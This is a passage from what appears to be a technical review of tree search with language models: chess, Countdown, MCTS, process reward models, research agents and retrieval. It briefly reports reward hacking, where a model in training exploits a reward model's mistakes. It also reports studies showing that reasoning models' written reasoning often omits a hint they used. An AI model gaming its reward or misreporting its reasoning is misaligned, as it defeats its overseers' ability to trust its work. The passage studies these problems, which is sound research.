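Schultz and colleagues used Stockfish to build the game trees for internal search. The trees were up to three moves deep, with two to five moves per position. Written out as text, they made up 40% of the additional training data. The other 60% was the same kind as the original training data.

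The prompt specifies the breadth and depth of the tree. The model's text includes the positions, their values and the comparison that leads to its choice. Schultz and colleagues give an example in which the model considers three moves:

| Move | First estimate of winning | Opponent's chance after the best reply | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen to d6 | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| Queen takes g6 | 52% | 34% | 66% |
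| Rook to e2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The revised estimate is 100% minus the opponent's chance of winning. Without search, the model would have moved its queen to d6. After writing out the replies, it chose to capture on g6, the only winning move. No outside program compared the three numbers.

The model produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time on 5,980 positions from existing games. This shows that it could follow the procedure, but the values it assigned could still have been wrong. Its playing strength rose as the trees grew, up to a breadth of four and a depth of two.

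Here, a user can change the breadth and depth of the search by editing the prompt, although Besta and colleagues say that nobody can manipulate the structure of an implicit model's reasoning. Replacing the search method would be harder and would probably require new training, whereas in external search an engineer could replace it by editing the controller.

### The missing comparison at equal compute

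Schultz and colleagues do not compare external and internal search at equal compute. Their charts plot external search against the number of simulations and internal search against the number of tokens. Internal search was rated between about 2,870 and 2,930, below the 2,988 that external search reached with 100 simulations.

This does not show that external search is more efficient, because the budgets hardly overlap. A full tree with a breadth of four and a depth of two contains $1+4+16=21$ positions, while an external search with 100 simulations can evaluate about five times as many. Internal search gained up to about 60 points from its 21 positions, so it may have gained more per position.

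Even the number of positions isn't a fair measure of computation, because the model processes an increasingly long text in internal search, while external search can send it one position at a time. In internal search, the model also writes a single value for each move, so it probably loses the benefit of averaging over the 64 ranges, which added 48 points without search. Schultz and colleagues also ended the internal-search games once one side had a decisive advantage, because the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in winning positions.

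The results are also hard to extend beyond games. MAV can't hold a conversation, and its training depended on billions of positions that game engines could label. Schultz and colleagues consider it an open question how to design good value functions for general conversation.

### Learning from written searches

The internal search in chess builds on an earlier experiment in *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which used the number puzzle Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target varies. One problem is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. A solution is 74 − 44 = 30, then 36 − 24 = 12, then 30 − 12 = 18. A written search also includes the failed attempts. In one example, the search finds 30 early, explores four other first steps and then returns to finish the solution.

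Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 written searches with twelve simple search programs, and only 57% of them reached the target. They trained one model of 250 million parameters on the searches and another on clean solutions to the same problems. On problems with new sets of numbers, the first model solved 51.27% and the second 25.73%.

The failed attempts were clearly useful for training, but the model trained on them also wrote much more text per problem, so part of its advantage may come from the extra compute.

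The programs that wrote the searches were slightly more accurate on average than the model trained on those searches, so moving the search into the weights reduced accuracy at first. The programs had an easier task because ordinary code did their arithmetic, while the model did its own and made about two mistakes per search.

Unlike the fixed programs, the model could then improve with practice. Gandhi and colleagues trained it further, either on its own successful searches or with a reward for short, correct ones, and accuracy rose by 5 or 6 points. The improved models also solved about 4% of a set of problems that none of the twelve programs could solve. Although that is a small share, the models had evidently learned to do more than copy one of the programs.

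A search written out as text can still be partly hidden. The model wrote down the current numbers, its moves between branches and its checks for the target. Gandhi and colleagues left out of the text how it scored branches and chose which to skip, so that the network would have to learn to do both internally.

The model could handle only 4,096 tokens, but a search with five starting numbers instead of four could take 60,000. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) explains that Gandhi and colleagues used rules of thumb to keep the searches short, which made them less successful. An external controller can avoid this problem by sending the model only one branch at a time. Gandhi and colleagues expected external search to be more efficient for real-world tasks in the short term, but thought internal search might do better later because it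 can learn.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea, which they called journey learning, to mathematics in ordinary language. In *O1 Replication Journey*, they found that training on just 327 written searches raised accuracy on MATH by more than 8 points compared with training on direct solutions.

Search can also improve the weights without leaving failed attempts in the training text. In *rStar-Math* (2025), Guan, Zhang and colleagues used MCTS to find solutions in which each step came with Python code that ran correctly. They trained a policy model and an evaluator on the results, then repeated the process with the improved models, for four rounds in total. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on MATH rose from 58.8% to 90.0%. But the final system also ran an external search on the test problems, so the 90.0% reflects both better weights and the search.

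### Learning to branch

When a whole search is written as one text, a disadvantage is that the failed branches stay in the model's input. In *TSLM*, Kim, Doo and Seo (2026) trained a model on whole search trees but kept the branches separate. At each node, the model lists several possible next steps and marks each as worth extending, a dead end or a solution. Because it writes these steps in one list, it can take earlier ones into account and avoid repeating them.

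A program then copies each promising branch into a separate text and has the model extend it. The model's input includes the steps that led to that point, but not unrelated branches. TSLM's search is partly external, because an outside program stores the branches and sets the order in which to explore them. Kim and colleagues nonetheless describe the search as internalised, since the network proposes and prunes the branches.

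One study compared five ways of using Llama-3-8B. Its grid task was to find the shortest path around obstacles. The training grids were at most 10 by 10 squares, and the test grids were up to 20 by 20.

| Training and method | Game of 24 | Larger grids | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on single solutions | 17.0% | 33.0% | 55.8% |
| Trained on single solutions, used in *Tree of Thoughts* | 32.0% | 42.7% | 62.3% |
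| Trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) | 15.0% | 6.0% | 60.8% |
| Trained to write the whole search in one text | 47.0% | 81.1% | 55.9% |
| TSLM | 100% | 91.5% | 61.6% |

The method in the second row has an advantage, because a problem counts as solved if any of the first 100 final nodes is correct. TSLM still did far better on the Game of 24 and the grids. Kim and colleagues conclude that external search does not generalise to harder problems and that a model must learn the search procedure during training.

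That conclusion is too strong. The model used in *Tree of Thoughts* had trained only on single correct solutions, while TSLM had trained on whole trees with labelled dead ends. A fair test of external search would use a policy model and an evaluator trained on the same trees. The reported results are also inconsistent, since the TSLM paper's conclusion gives 76.5% for TSLM and 26% for *Tree of Thoughts* on larger grids, instead of 91.5% and 42.7%.

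Comparing the last two rows is more informative, because both models learned from searches that included failures. The main difference is that TSLM gets each branch separately, while the other model has to work through a single long text. TSLM's lead suggests that having an outside program separate the branches helps even when the network has learned how to search.

TSLM also recognised 97 out of 100 unsolvable Game of 24 puzzles by running out of branches to explore. The models trained on single solutions gave invalid answers instead. Kim and colleagues needed checkable solutions to build their training trees, so the method is hard to apply to tasks such as creative writing.

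### Why DeepSeek gave up tree search in training

The Chinese company DeepSeek obtained internal search without training on search trees. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning. The model wrote many solutions to each problem, and training made it more likely to produce the kinds of text that earned a higher reward. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and the output followed the required format, not on how the model reasoned.

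As training progressed, R1-Zero wrote longer solutions and more often checked its work and tried alternative approaches. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote over 16 solutions raised this to 86.7%, so an external vote still helped a model that could search internally.

DeepSeek had also tried process reward models (PRMs) and MCTS early in the project, but abandoned both. It had three objections to PRMs:

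- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale well.
- A model in training learns to exploit the PRM's mistakes to get high scores without reasoning better. Retraining the PRM to prevent this takes more compute and complicates the process.

DeepSeek tried MCTS by dividing answers into parts, searching for solutions with a value model, and training both the language model and the value model on the results. It intended to reproduce the cycle of search and training that had worked for Go. But a text has far more possible continuations than a board game has legal moves, so DeepSeek limited how far each node could branch, which sometimes left the search stuck on mediocre solutions.

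The value model was another problem because it guided every step and was hard to train. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which includes the project as a case study, explains that this kept the model from improving itself through repeated rounds of search.

DeepSeek conceded that MCTS can improve results at inference, when the model is in use, if it has a pre-trained value model. But DeepSeek failed to keep improving the networks with their own searches. The report gives no measurements for the abandoned attempts, so they show only that one well-equipped company could not make its design work.

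### Tree search returns to reinforcement learning

Two systems from 2025 put tree search back into training and avoided some of DeepSeek's difficulties. *TreeRL*, by Hou, Hu and colleagues, estimates the worth of a step from the share of solutions branching from it that end in the correct answer, instead of training a separate reward model. A step gets more credit if three of its four continuations succeed than if only one does.

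These scores come from the current model's own solutions and the known answers, so there is no PRM for the model to exploit. TreeRL also branches where the model is most uncertain about its next words, which uses the token budget better than branching at random. In experiments on mathematics and programming, TreeRL did better than reinforcement learning with independent chains.

*DeepSearch* (2025) builds a search tree for each training problem but changes the selection phase of MCTS. It compares the unexplored nodes across the whole tree and can go straight to the most promising one, instead of descending from the root. It then extracts paths from the tree, including wrong and unfinished ones, with a value for each step.

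Both systems use the tree to produce better training signals, and the trained model can then work without it. They depend on problems whose final answers a program can check. DeepSeek's objections are therefore weaker for mathematics and programming than for general reasoning, where no such check exists.

### Chess without an outside tree

A network may also look ahead without writing anything down. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a network could play chess without a tree search. The researchers used Stockfish 16 to label positions and moves from 10 million games, which gave about 15 billion training examples. Their largest model, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict Stockfish's values directly.

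A program has the model evaluate every legal move and plays the one with the highest value. Schultz and colleagues report that this method earned a blitz rating of 2,895 against human players on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. The program used search only when the five best moves all had a winning chance above 99%. The network's values did not show which of these moves would finish the game, so Stockfish broke the tie.

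The result shows that training can compress much of what a search finds into weights that work without a search tree. The copy is imperfect, though. In Schultz and colleagues' tournament, this model had an estimated rating of 2,926, while Stockfish at full strength had 3,474.

A chess network that plays well without tree search might recognise patterns that usually call for a certain move, or it might work out what will happen a few moves later. Strong play alone doesn't show which. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for the second possibility in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied the network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero without the tree search that the engine normally uses.

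The researchers used puzzles in which the best first move works only because of a later move. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position in which that first move was no longer best. They ran the network on both positions and copied some activations from the altered run into the original one, one square at a time. If the network's probability for the correct first move dropped sharply, the activations on that square must have mattered to the network's choice.

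The destination square of the player's second move was unusually important, even though the network had to output only the first move. Attention heads pass information between positions in a transformer's input, and Jenner and colleagues also found some that carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. Disabling these connections made the network worse at finding the correct first move.

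They also trained a small classifier to read the player's second move from the activations. It was right 92% of the time in positions where the network had found a single best line of play. A classifier like this shows only that the activations contain the information. The copying experiments are stronger evidence because they show that the network uses information about future moves to choose the current one.

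This is still much less than a full tree search. Jenner and colleagues studied selected puzzles and found signs that the network followed one good line a few moves ahead, but not signs that it compared many branches. It is also unclear how far the finding applies to language models that work on ordinary text.

But even this limited look-ahead is hard to reconcile with the idea that weights hold only static knowledge. The weights stay the same during a game, but the activations they produce depend on the position and can represent moves not yet played. A chess program's code doesn't change during a game either, and it contains a method as well as facts. When Schultz and colleagues ran MCTS around their network, they may have added a larger search to a smaller one already inside it.

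## Experiments that swap one part of the system and keep the rest

If tree search separates reasoning from knowledge, an engineer should be able to replace either one without changing the other, as Bill van Melle did when he replaced MYCIN's medical rules and kept its inference engine.

### What lies outside the weights

In a typical system, the functions have these locations:

| Function | Location |
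|---|---|
| Storing nodes, scores and visit counts | The outside program |
| Choosing the next node | A rule in the outside program, applied to numbers that mostly come from weights |
| Proposing steps | The policy model's weights |
| Predicting the result of a step | The language model's weights, or sometimes a simulator or game engine |
| Scoring a node | The weights of the policy model or a trained evaluator, or sometimes an exact check |
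| Supplying facts | Mostly weights, sometimes retrieved documents |

The table separates control from the network, but reasoning and knowledge each occur on both sides. In the Game of 24, the language model works out that 13 − 9 leaves 4, 4 and 10, and the controller goes back to an older branch when a new one looks bad. Both steps are reasoning. Code can contain knowledge too. For example, RAP's count of the goals reached depends on what an engineer knew about block puzzles.

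Swapping one part of a system can show whether the parts are compatible, meaning that the system still runs with the new part. A stricter test is whether they are independent, meaning that the best choice of one part doesn't depend on the others. Suppose adding tree search raises a system's score by five points with one language model and lowers it by five with another. An engineer can exchange the models without editing the search code, but whether the search helps depends on the model.

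### Several companies' models in one tree

*Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, presents Adaptive Branching Monte Carlo Tree Search (AB-MCTS), a method whose controller can use several language models in the same search. Each node holds a whole solution. At every node on its way down the tree, the controller either goes "wider" by generating another solution from that node or goes "deeper" by moving to an existing one.

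To choose, the controller keeps a probability distribution for the score that each option is likely to produce. It draws a random number from each distribution and takes the option with the highest one. In one version, an option that has produced $n$ scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$ has a distribution with the mean

$$\frac{0.5+r_1+\dots+r_n}{1+n}.$$

Scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 give an estimated mean of 0.65. An untried option has an estimated mean of 0.5, but its random draws vary so widely that the search often picks it anyway. With several language models, each node has a separate "wider" option for each model, so the same procedure also selects which model to call.

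Misaki and colleagues tested this on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The models wrote the rule as a Python program. Ordinary code ran the program on the example pairs and scored it by the share it got right.

| Method, with 250 model calls per puzzle | Puzzles with at least one correct solution |
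|---|---|
| o4-mini, independent solutions | 23% |
| o4-mini, AB-MCTS | 27.5% |
| o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, AB-MCTS | Just over 30% |

The tree's lead with o4-mini alone is about five puzzles, and adding the other two models gained three or four more. Finding a correct solution is also easier than recognising it. The official test allows only two answers per puzzle, and when a simple rule picked two from the tree, the three-model system scored 19.2%. The rule therefore missed the correct solution for more than a third of the puzzles the system had solved.

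Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* describes a system that combines three models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, that nobody had trained to work together. They were compatible because each could read a program and write a better one. On one puzzle that none of them solved alone, o4-mini wrote a wrong solution, and the other two used it as a hint to find the right one. Independent sampling can't do this, because no model sees another's attempt.

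It is less clear how much the shared tree contributed overall. Misaki and colleagues ran independent sampling only with o4-mini, so part of the gain from using three models may come from their different strengths rather than from the tree. A fairer control would divide the 250 calls among the three models without a tree. Sakana AI's *UnMaskFork*, a 2026 follow-up, reports that cooperation also helps in coding and mathematics with diffusion language models, which don't write text strictly from left to right.

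The same paper's experiments with single models give a better test of independence. Each method had 128 calls per problem:

| Task and method | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, independent solutions | 37.8% | 40.7% |
| LiveCodeBench, ordinary MCTS | 36.7% | 43.2% |
| LiveCodeBench, AB-MCTS | 38.9% | 43.0% |
| CodeContest, independent solutions | 37.9% | 43.2% |
| CodeContest, ordinary MCTS | 37.5% | 43.8% |
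| CodeContest, AB-MCTS | 40.6% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI, independent solutions | 15.0% | 18.6% |
| ARC-AGI, ordinary MCTS | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| ARC-AGI, AB-MCTS | 12.3% | 16.0% |

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, ordinary MCTS ranked last of the study's six methods with GPT-4o but first with DeepSeek-V3. The controller was the same, so its value depended on the model. AB-MCTS was less sensitive to the change of model, and this version of it had the best average rank. On the original ARC-AGI puzzles, generating independent solutions worked best with both models, although AB-MCTS overtook this method when Misaki and colleagues raised DeepSeek-V3's budget to 512 calls.

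### Adding a search to unchanged weights

An engineer can also keep the weights and add the controller, as Acuna, Lu and colleagues (2025) did in *Socratic-MCTS*. They used InternVL2.5-78B, a model that answers questions about images and had no training in long chains of reasoning.

Each node holds a subquestion and its answer. The model proposes up to six subquestions at the first level and three at each later level. It answers each one from the image alone, without the earlier steps, because Acuna and colleagues found that earlier mistakes otherwise spread. To score a node, the program adds each of eight closing phrases, such as "Summarizing, we have:", to the reasoning so far, and the model completes each version. The more the eight answers agree, the higher the node's score. If the model is more than 90% confident in its first direct answer, the program skips the search.

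| Questions | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, liberal arts | 53.8% | 54.4% | 62.8% |
| MMMU-Pro, other subjects | 50.7% | 47.9% | 49.2% |
| MMMU-Pro, all | 51.7% | 50.6% | 53.7% |
| MMStar | 69.2% | 68.9% | 71.1% |
| MathVista, multiple choice | 74.0% | 76.3% | 78.2% |

The weights were the same in all three columns, so the model must already have had the knowledge for the additional correct answers. Acuna and colleagues think the search helps the model connect scattered pieces of knowledge. That would fit the large gain in liberal arts, which here includes music, history and economics. In the remaining subjects, mostly science and engineering, the search did slightly worse than answering directly. If the outside program had supplied reasoning that the model lacked, it would probably have helped in those subjects too.

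A method that used prompts to break questions into subquestions, without a tree, scored only 28.0% on MMMU-Pro, so the subquestions alone weren't enough. But these results come from single runs, and Acuna and colleagues didn't compare the search with a majority vote. They concede that voting over many answers may be more practical, since tree search uses the hardware less efficiently. They also found that the model often ignored the reasoning in its context and kept to the answer it already favoured, so the controller can add subquestions to the text but can't ensure that the network uses them.

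### A mathematics evaluator on programming problems

A PRM learns from the solutions in its training data, so applying it to another subject tests whether it has learned something general about good reasoning. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one PRM on mathematics and another on programming, both starting from Qwen2.5-72B. They then used each PRM to choose among several programs written by the same policy model.

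The table gives averages over four sets of programming problems. The two Coder models wrote eight programs per problem and QwQ wrote four.

| Policy model | One program | Majority vote | Mathematics PRM | Programming PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5% | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

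The PRM trained on mathematics did at least as well as the one trained on programming. It scored higher on most of the benchmarks, but not on MBPP+ with the smallest policy model or with QwQ.

This result would be stronger evidence for a general skill of judging reasoning if Qwen2.5-72B had not already learned a great deal about programming before it was trained as either PRM. It may have learned to output a score from the mathematics data, but relied on its earlier knowledge of code to judge which programs looked right. Ruling this out would require training the evaluator from a model whose training data contained no code.

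Chen, Wang and colleagues also examined what kinds of solutions the PRMs favoured. Mathematics and programming solutions that the PRMs selected produced more similar patterns of activity in a reference network than unselected ones did, and solutions that included some rethinking got higher scores. Rewarding visible rethinking could be useful in both subjects, but it could also raise the scores of wrong solutions that only appear careful.

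The transfer test used best-of-N, so it doesn't show whether the mathematics PRM could guide a search through half-written programs. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared search methods only on mathematics. As the number of generated solutions grew, MCTS did best, followed by beam search, best-of-N and majority voting. When they fixed the running time instead, best-of-N led at first and MCTS overtook it later. Cinquin and colleagues used a different PRM and got a less favourable result for MCTS. Together, the two results suggest that no ranking of search methods holds for all evaluators.

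### Scores that depend on who finishes the solution

The chance that a half-finished solution will end correctly depends on which policy model finishes it. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, point out that a PRM estimates this chance without any information about which model that will be. If a strong model would finish a solution correctly 90% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time, a single score can't be right for both.

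They measured the error by having each policy model complete the same partial solution many times and comparing its success rate with the PRM's score. Their main PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, was one of the best small ones available, but its scores were usually too high. With a small reasoning model, R1-Qwen-7B, the average gap between score and success rate was 11 percentage points on MATH500 and 51 points on the harder AIME problems. With Llama-3.2-1B, it was 28 points on MATH500.

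Scores that are all too high may not matter for best-of-N and beam search, which use only the order of the scores and make the same choices if that order is right. The size of the scores matters when a program compares or combines them with other numbers. ReST-MCTS* stops when a value reaches 0.9, and MCTS selection rules add a node's average score to a bonus on a fixed scale.

Park and colleagues give another example, in which the program uses the score to decide how many solutions to generate. If each solution is correct with probability $p$, the number needed for a probability $C$ of at least one correct solution is

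$$N=\frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)},$$

rounded up. For $C=0.99$ and $p=0.5$, this gives seven solutions. If the PRM estimates $p$ as 0.9, the program generates only two, and the real chance that either is correct is 75%.

In Park and colleagues' experiment on MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B solved 46.6% of the problems with one attempt and 64.4% with best-of-64. When the program used the original scores from the process reward model (PRM) to set the number of attempts, it almost always stopped after one, and accuracy was 46.7%. Park and colleagues then retrained the PRM on success rates measured with the policy model, and had it output a cautious lower estimate as well as a middle one. With these scores, the program reached 62.2% with 36% as many attempts as best-of-64.

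The repair worked well, even on the AIME problems, which are unlike the mathematics problems used for retraining. On AIME, R1-Qwen-7B's gap shrank from 51 points to 7. But the PRM isn't an independent part, because it needs new measurements for each policy model. If an engineer replaces the policy model and leaves the PRM unchanged, the PRM's scores can mean something different.

### No best search method for all models

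Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, varied the policy model (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), the PRM (1.5 to 72 billion) and the difficulty of the problems. They ran each combination with best-of-N, beam search and diverse verifier tree search, which runs several beam searches separately so that they don't all follow the same idea. They left out MCTS because they considered looking several steps ahead inefficient.

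With Llama-3.1-8B as the policy model, the tree methods improved as the budget grew when they used PRMs from the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math families. They did worse than majority voting when they used Math-Shepherd and the RLHFlow PRMs. Best-of-N, which doesn't depend on early scores, was usually the better choice with those PRMs.

Liu and colleagues attribute much of this to PRMs being trained on one model's solutions and then scoring another's. Solution length can also matter. Two RLHFlow PRMs were trained on responses averaging 237 and 333 tokens. In one example with the same policy model, the first PRM gave high scores to short solutions and led the search to a wrong answer, while the second led it to the correct answer but used more tokens.

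The policy model and the difficulty of the problem also changed which method did best:

| Policy model | Easy problems | Medium problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7 billion parameters | Best-of-N | Beam search | Beam search |
| 7 to 32 billion | Diverse tree search | Diverse tree search | Beam search |
| 72 billion | Best-of-N | Best-of-N | Best-of-N |

A problem counts as easy if the model solves it in at least half of its single attempts and as hard if it solves it in less than a tenth, so difficulty depends on the model. The pattern agrees with the calculation for the ten-step problem. Choosing among steps helps most when the policy model often gets them wrong, and a 72-billion-parameter model gets them wrong less often than a smaller one.

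Liu and colleagues found that a one-billion-parameter model beat Llama-3.1-405B on MATH-500 once they had chosen a suitable search method for it. This shows how much a good controller and evaluator can add, but it doesn't mean that one billion parameters held enough knowledge to solve the problems, because the evaluator has its own weights and in these experiments could be much larger than the policy model.

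### Changing the search rule in research agents

The search rule is the easiest part to replace, because it is ordinary code. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo and colleagues (2025) varied it separately from the operators, which are the prompts an agent uses to have its language model change a solution. Their agents worked on MLE-bench, a collection of 75 past machine learning competitions from Kaggle. Each node in the tree is a complete program that trains a model and makes predictions. *DrugSAGE* (2026) lists the four operators of Toledo and colleagues' system, AIRA-dojo, as drafting, improving, debugging and analysing a program.

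Toledo and colleagues compared a greedy rule, MCTS and evolutionary search, which keeps a population of programs and produces new ones from the best. They first used the operators of AIDE, an earlier agent. According to the summary in *ScienceFlow* (2026), the more advanced search rules helped only marginally with those operators, which were a key bottleneck. When Toledo and colleagues paired better operators with a suitable search rule, the share of competitions in which the agent won a medal rose from 39.6% to 47.7% on a smaller version of the benchmark.

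Full independence would rule out this kind of interaction. If every attempted improvement makes similar small changes, trying them in a better order gains little. The evaluator caused problems here too, even though it was an exact calculation. The agent saw scores on validation data, but the medals depended on hidden test data, and a program can do well on validation data by luck.

Replacing the language model had a larger effect. *MARS* (2026) tests AIRA-dojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro in the same environment. The newer model raised the medal rate from 20.0% to 31.1% and the share of valid submissions from 82.2% to 97.8%. These rates aren't comparable with those of Toledo and colleagues, but they show how much of the agent's performance came from the weights.

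A more recent test held the model constant and changed the strategy. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave six research agents the same language model, GPT-5.4, and the same software for editing code and running experiments. The agents tried to improve existing programs for 18 machine learning tasks, with 100 experiments per run and three runs per task. Improvement is the gain over the original program divided by the full range of the task's measure. The table includes a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, which Zou and colleagues designed after seeing the first results.

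| Agent | Search rule | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | Greedy at first, several branches when progress stops | 0.208 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best-first tree search in four stages | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy: keeps a change only if the score rises | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Improves the best program, repairs failed ones | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary search | 0.151 |
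| The AI Scientist v1 | Separate lines of work | 0.132 |
| AIRA | MCTS with UCT | 0.132 |

The simplest rule did nearly as well as the most complex, and MCTS tied for last. Two tasks account for about 80% of the difference between the greedy agent's average and AIRA's. On one of them, about measuring privacy risks, the greedy agent improved the program by 0.575 and AIRA by 0.011. But AIRA also did worst when Zou and colleagues counted how often each agent beat another, so its low rank doesn't depend on these two tasks alone.

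Zou and colleagues attribute the results to how often small changes improve the score. When many do, a greedy agent makes steady progress and a broad search wastes experiments, but when few do, the greedy agent gets stuck. Autoresearch ranked first on the tasks with frequent improvements and sixth on the others. AdaptiveSearch did well on both, but its design was based on results from the same 18 tasks.

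The comparison doesn't fully isolate the search rule, because each agent kept its own prompts and way of remembering earlier experiments. Zou and colleagues also removed the agents' code editors and some other components, which may have disadvantaged some agents. Even so, the controllers accounted for real differences between agents with identical weights. The best choice depended on the task, just as it depended on the model and the evaluator in the mathematics experiments.

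Newer agents change several parts together. *AIRA_2* (2026) aimed to remove three bottlenecks that Toledo and colleagues had identified. Its average percentile rank on 30 of the competitions was 81.5% after 24 hours, compared with 72.7% for the strongest earlier agent. By November 2026, *Pro² Agent* (2026) had won medals in 76.0% of all 75 competitions, with 48 hours for each. These results show how quickly the agents have improved, but not how much any one part contributed.

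### Moving the knowledge instead

Replacing the policy model changes both the stored facts and the way the system reasons, so it can't separate the two. To change only the facts, an engineer has to store them outside the model, for example in documents that the system retrieves during the search.

Two systems combine retrieval with MCTS. In *RAG-Star* (2024), Jiang, Chen and colleagues had the language model propose subquestions and answer them from its own knowledge. The system then checked the answers against retrieved documents and used the result to help score the node. In *MCTS-RAG* (2025), Hu, Zhao and colleagues made retrieval one of the search's possible actions, so a branch can fetch a document when one is needed and otherwise proceed by reasoning alone.

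This swap is the closest to van Melle's. An editor can correct a document, and the next search can use the correction without retraining. But the language model still has to write a useful query, identify the passage that answers it, and handle any conflict between that passage and its weights. All three tasks require knowledge of the subject. For example, a search for the cause of a fever works better if the model's weights already contain information about which diseases to look up.

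Researchers can also train a model to separate the two in its output. In *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models* (2024), Jin, Luo and colleagues trained models to mark each step as either recalling a fact or reasoning from facts already recalled. This improved the models' answers and helped users see whether a wrong answer came from a false memory or a bad inference. But the marks only divide the text. The same network writes both kinds of step, so nobody can take out its medical facts and put in legal ones.

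In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues investigated where the two abilities come from by estimating how strongly individual training documents influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the influential documents differed from one question to the next and often contained the answer. For simple mathematical problems, the same documents tended to influence the answers to many problems of one type. These documents usually didn't contain the answers, but many showed how to find them with a formula or code.

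Learning a fact is therefore different from learning a method, but training stores both in the weights. The network's "static knowledge" includes procedures for solving equations, just as the chess network's weights let it look a few moves ahead. Ruis and colleagues studied only three kinds of simple mathematical problem and a sample of the training data, so harder reasoning may depend on training data in other ways.

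## Tests of whether a search tree makes reasoning easier to understand

A search tree could help a reader understand how the program arrived at its answer, or why the networks wrote a particular step and scored it as they did. The program's log can fully record how it arrived at the answer, but a tree may not explain the networks' steps and scores any better than a chain of thought does.

### The control record and the contents of a node

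Suppose a problem asks for the original price of a coat that costs 80 dollars after a 20% discount. The policy model proposes three first steps, an evaluator scores them, and the controller keeps the best two:

| Proposed step | Score | Controller's action |
|---|---|---|
| A: Add 20% of 80, which gives 96 | 0.7 | Keep |
| B: Divide 80 by 0.8, which gives 100 | 0.3 | Delete |
| C: Call the original price x, so 0.8x = 80 | 0.6 | Keep |

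The log shows that the controller deleted B because it ranked third and only two steps could stay. A reader can also work out that any score above 0.6 would have saved B. Both statements are exact because the controller used only these three numbers.

But B is correct and A is wrong, since 20% off 96 dollars is 76.80. The log contains no reason for B's score of 0.3. Perhaps the evaluator's training data had few correct solutions that divide by a decimal, or perhaps the evaluator gives low scores to short steps. Both explanations fit the log equally well, so to choose between them an engineer would have to experiment on the network by rewording the step and running the evaluator again.

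With MCTS, a reader can learn a little more from the log. If B's score of 0.3 is the average of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 for three continuations, the reader can see which two lowered it. But those scores also came from the network. The explanation is complete only if ordinary code does the scoring, for example by running a program on a test case that it fails.

A log can also store the exact input to every model call, which lets a reader rule out some influences on the output. In *Socratic-MCTS*, the model answers each subquestion from the image alone, so a mistake in one answer can't have caused a mistake in the next. In a chain of thought, any earlier sentence could have affected a later one.

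If the policy model is a reasoning model, it may write thousands of tokens before it settles on a step. The record has a gap if the node holds only the step. As Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the Chain Breaks*, products such as ChatGPT often summarise or hide this intermediate text, so an engineer may have no access to it.

### How well written reasoning reflects the computation

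Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Lanham and colleagues developed several tests of this in 2023, which *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises:

- Get the model's answer without any reasoning and see whether it is the same.
- Insert a mistake into the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.
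- Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning and see whether the answer stays the same.
- Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler and see whether the answer survives.

If someone plants an error in the third step of a model's reasoning and the model still gives the same answer, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. Lanham and colleagues ran such tests on early Claude models and found that the results varied with the task.

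In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and other researchers at Anthropic instead put a hint about the answer in the prompt, picked out the cases where the model had evidently used it, and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. For the reasoning models, the share of these cases in which it did was often less than a fifth.

Newer results vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites tests by Young of 12 open-weight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Their faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's training method predicted its score better than its size did. In another 2026 experiment, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without lowering accuracy. In a third experiment, corrupting a step no longer affected the answer once the model was 70–85%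 of the way through its chain.

Reasoning models may still be more faithful than other language models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which they were much more faithful, but the comparison used only one kind of hint and one set of questions. These percentages come from different tests, so they don't show a trend over time.

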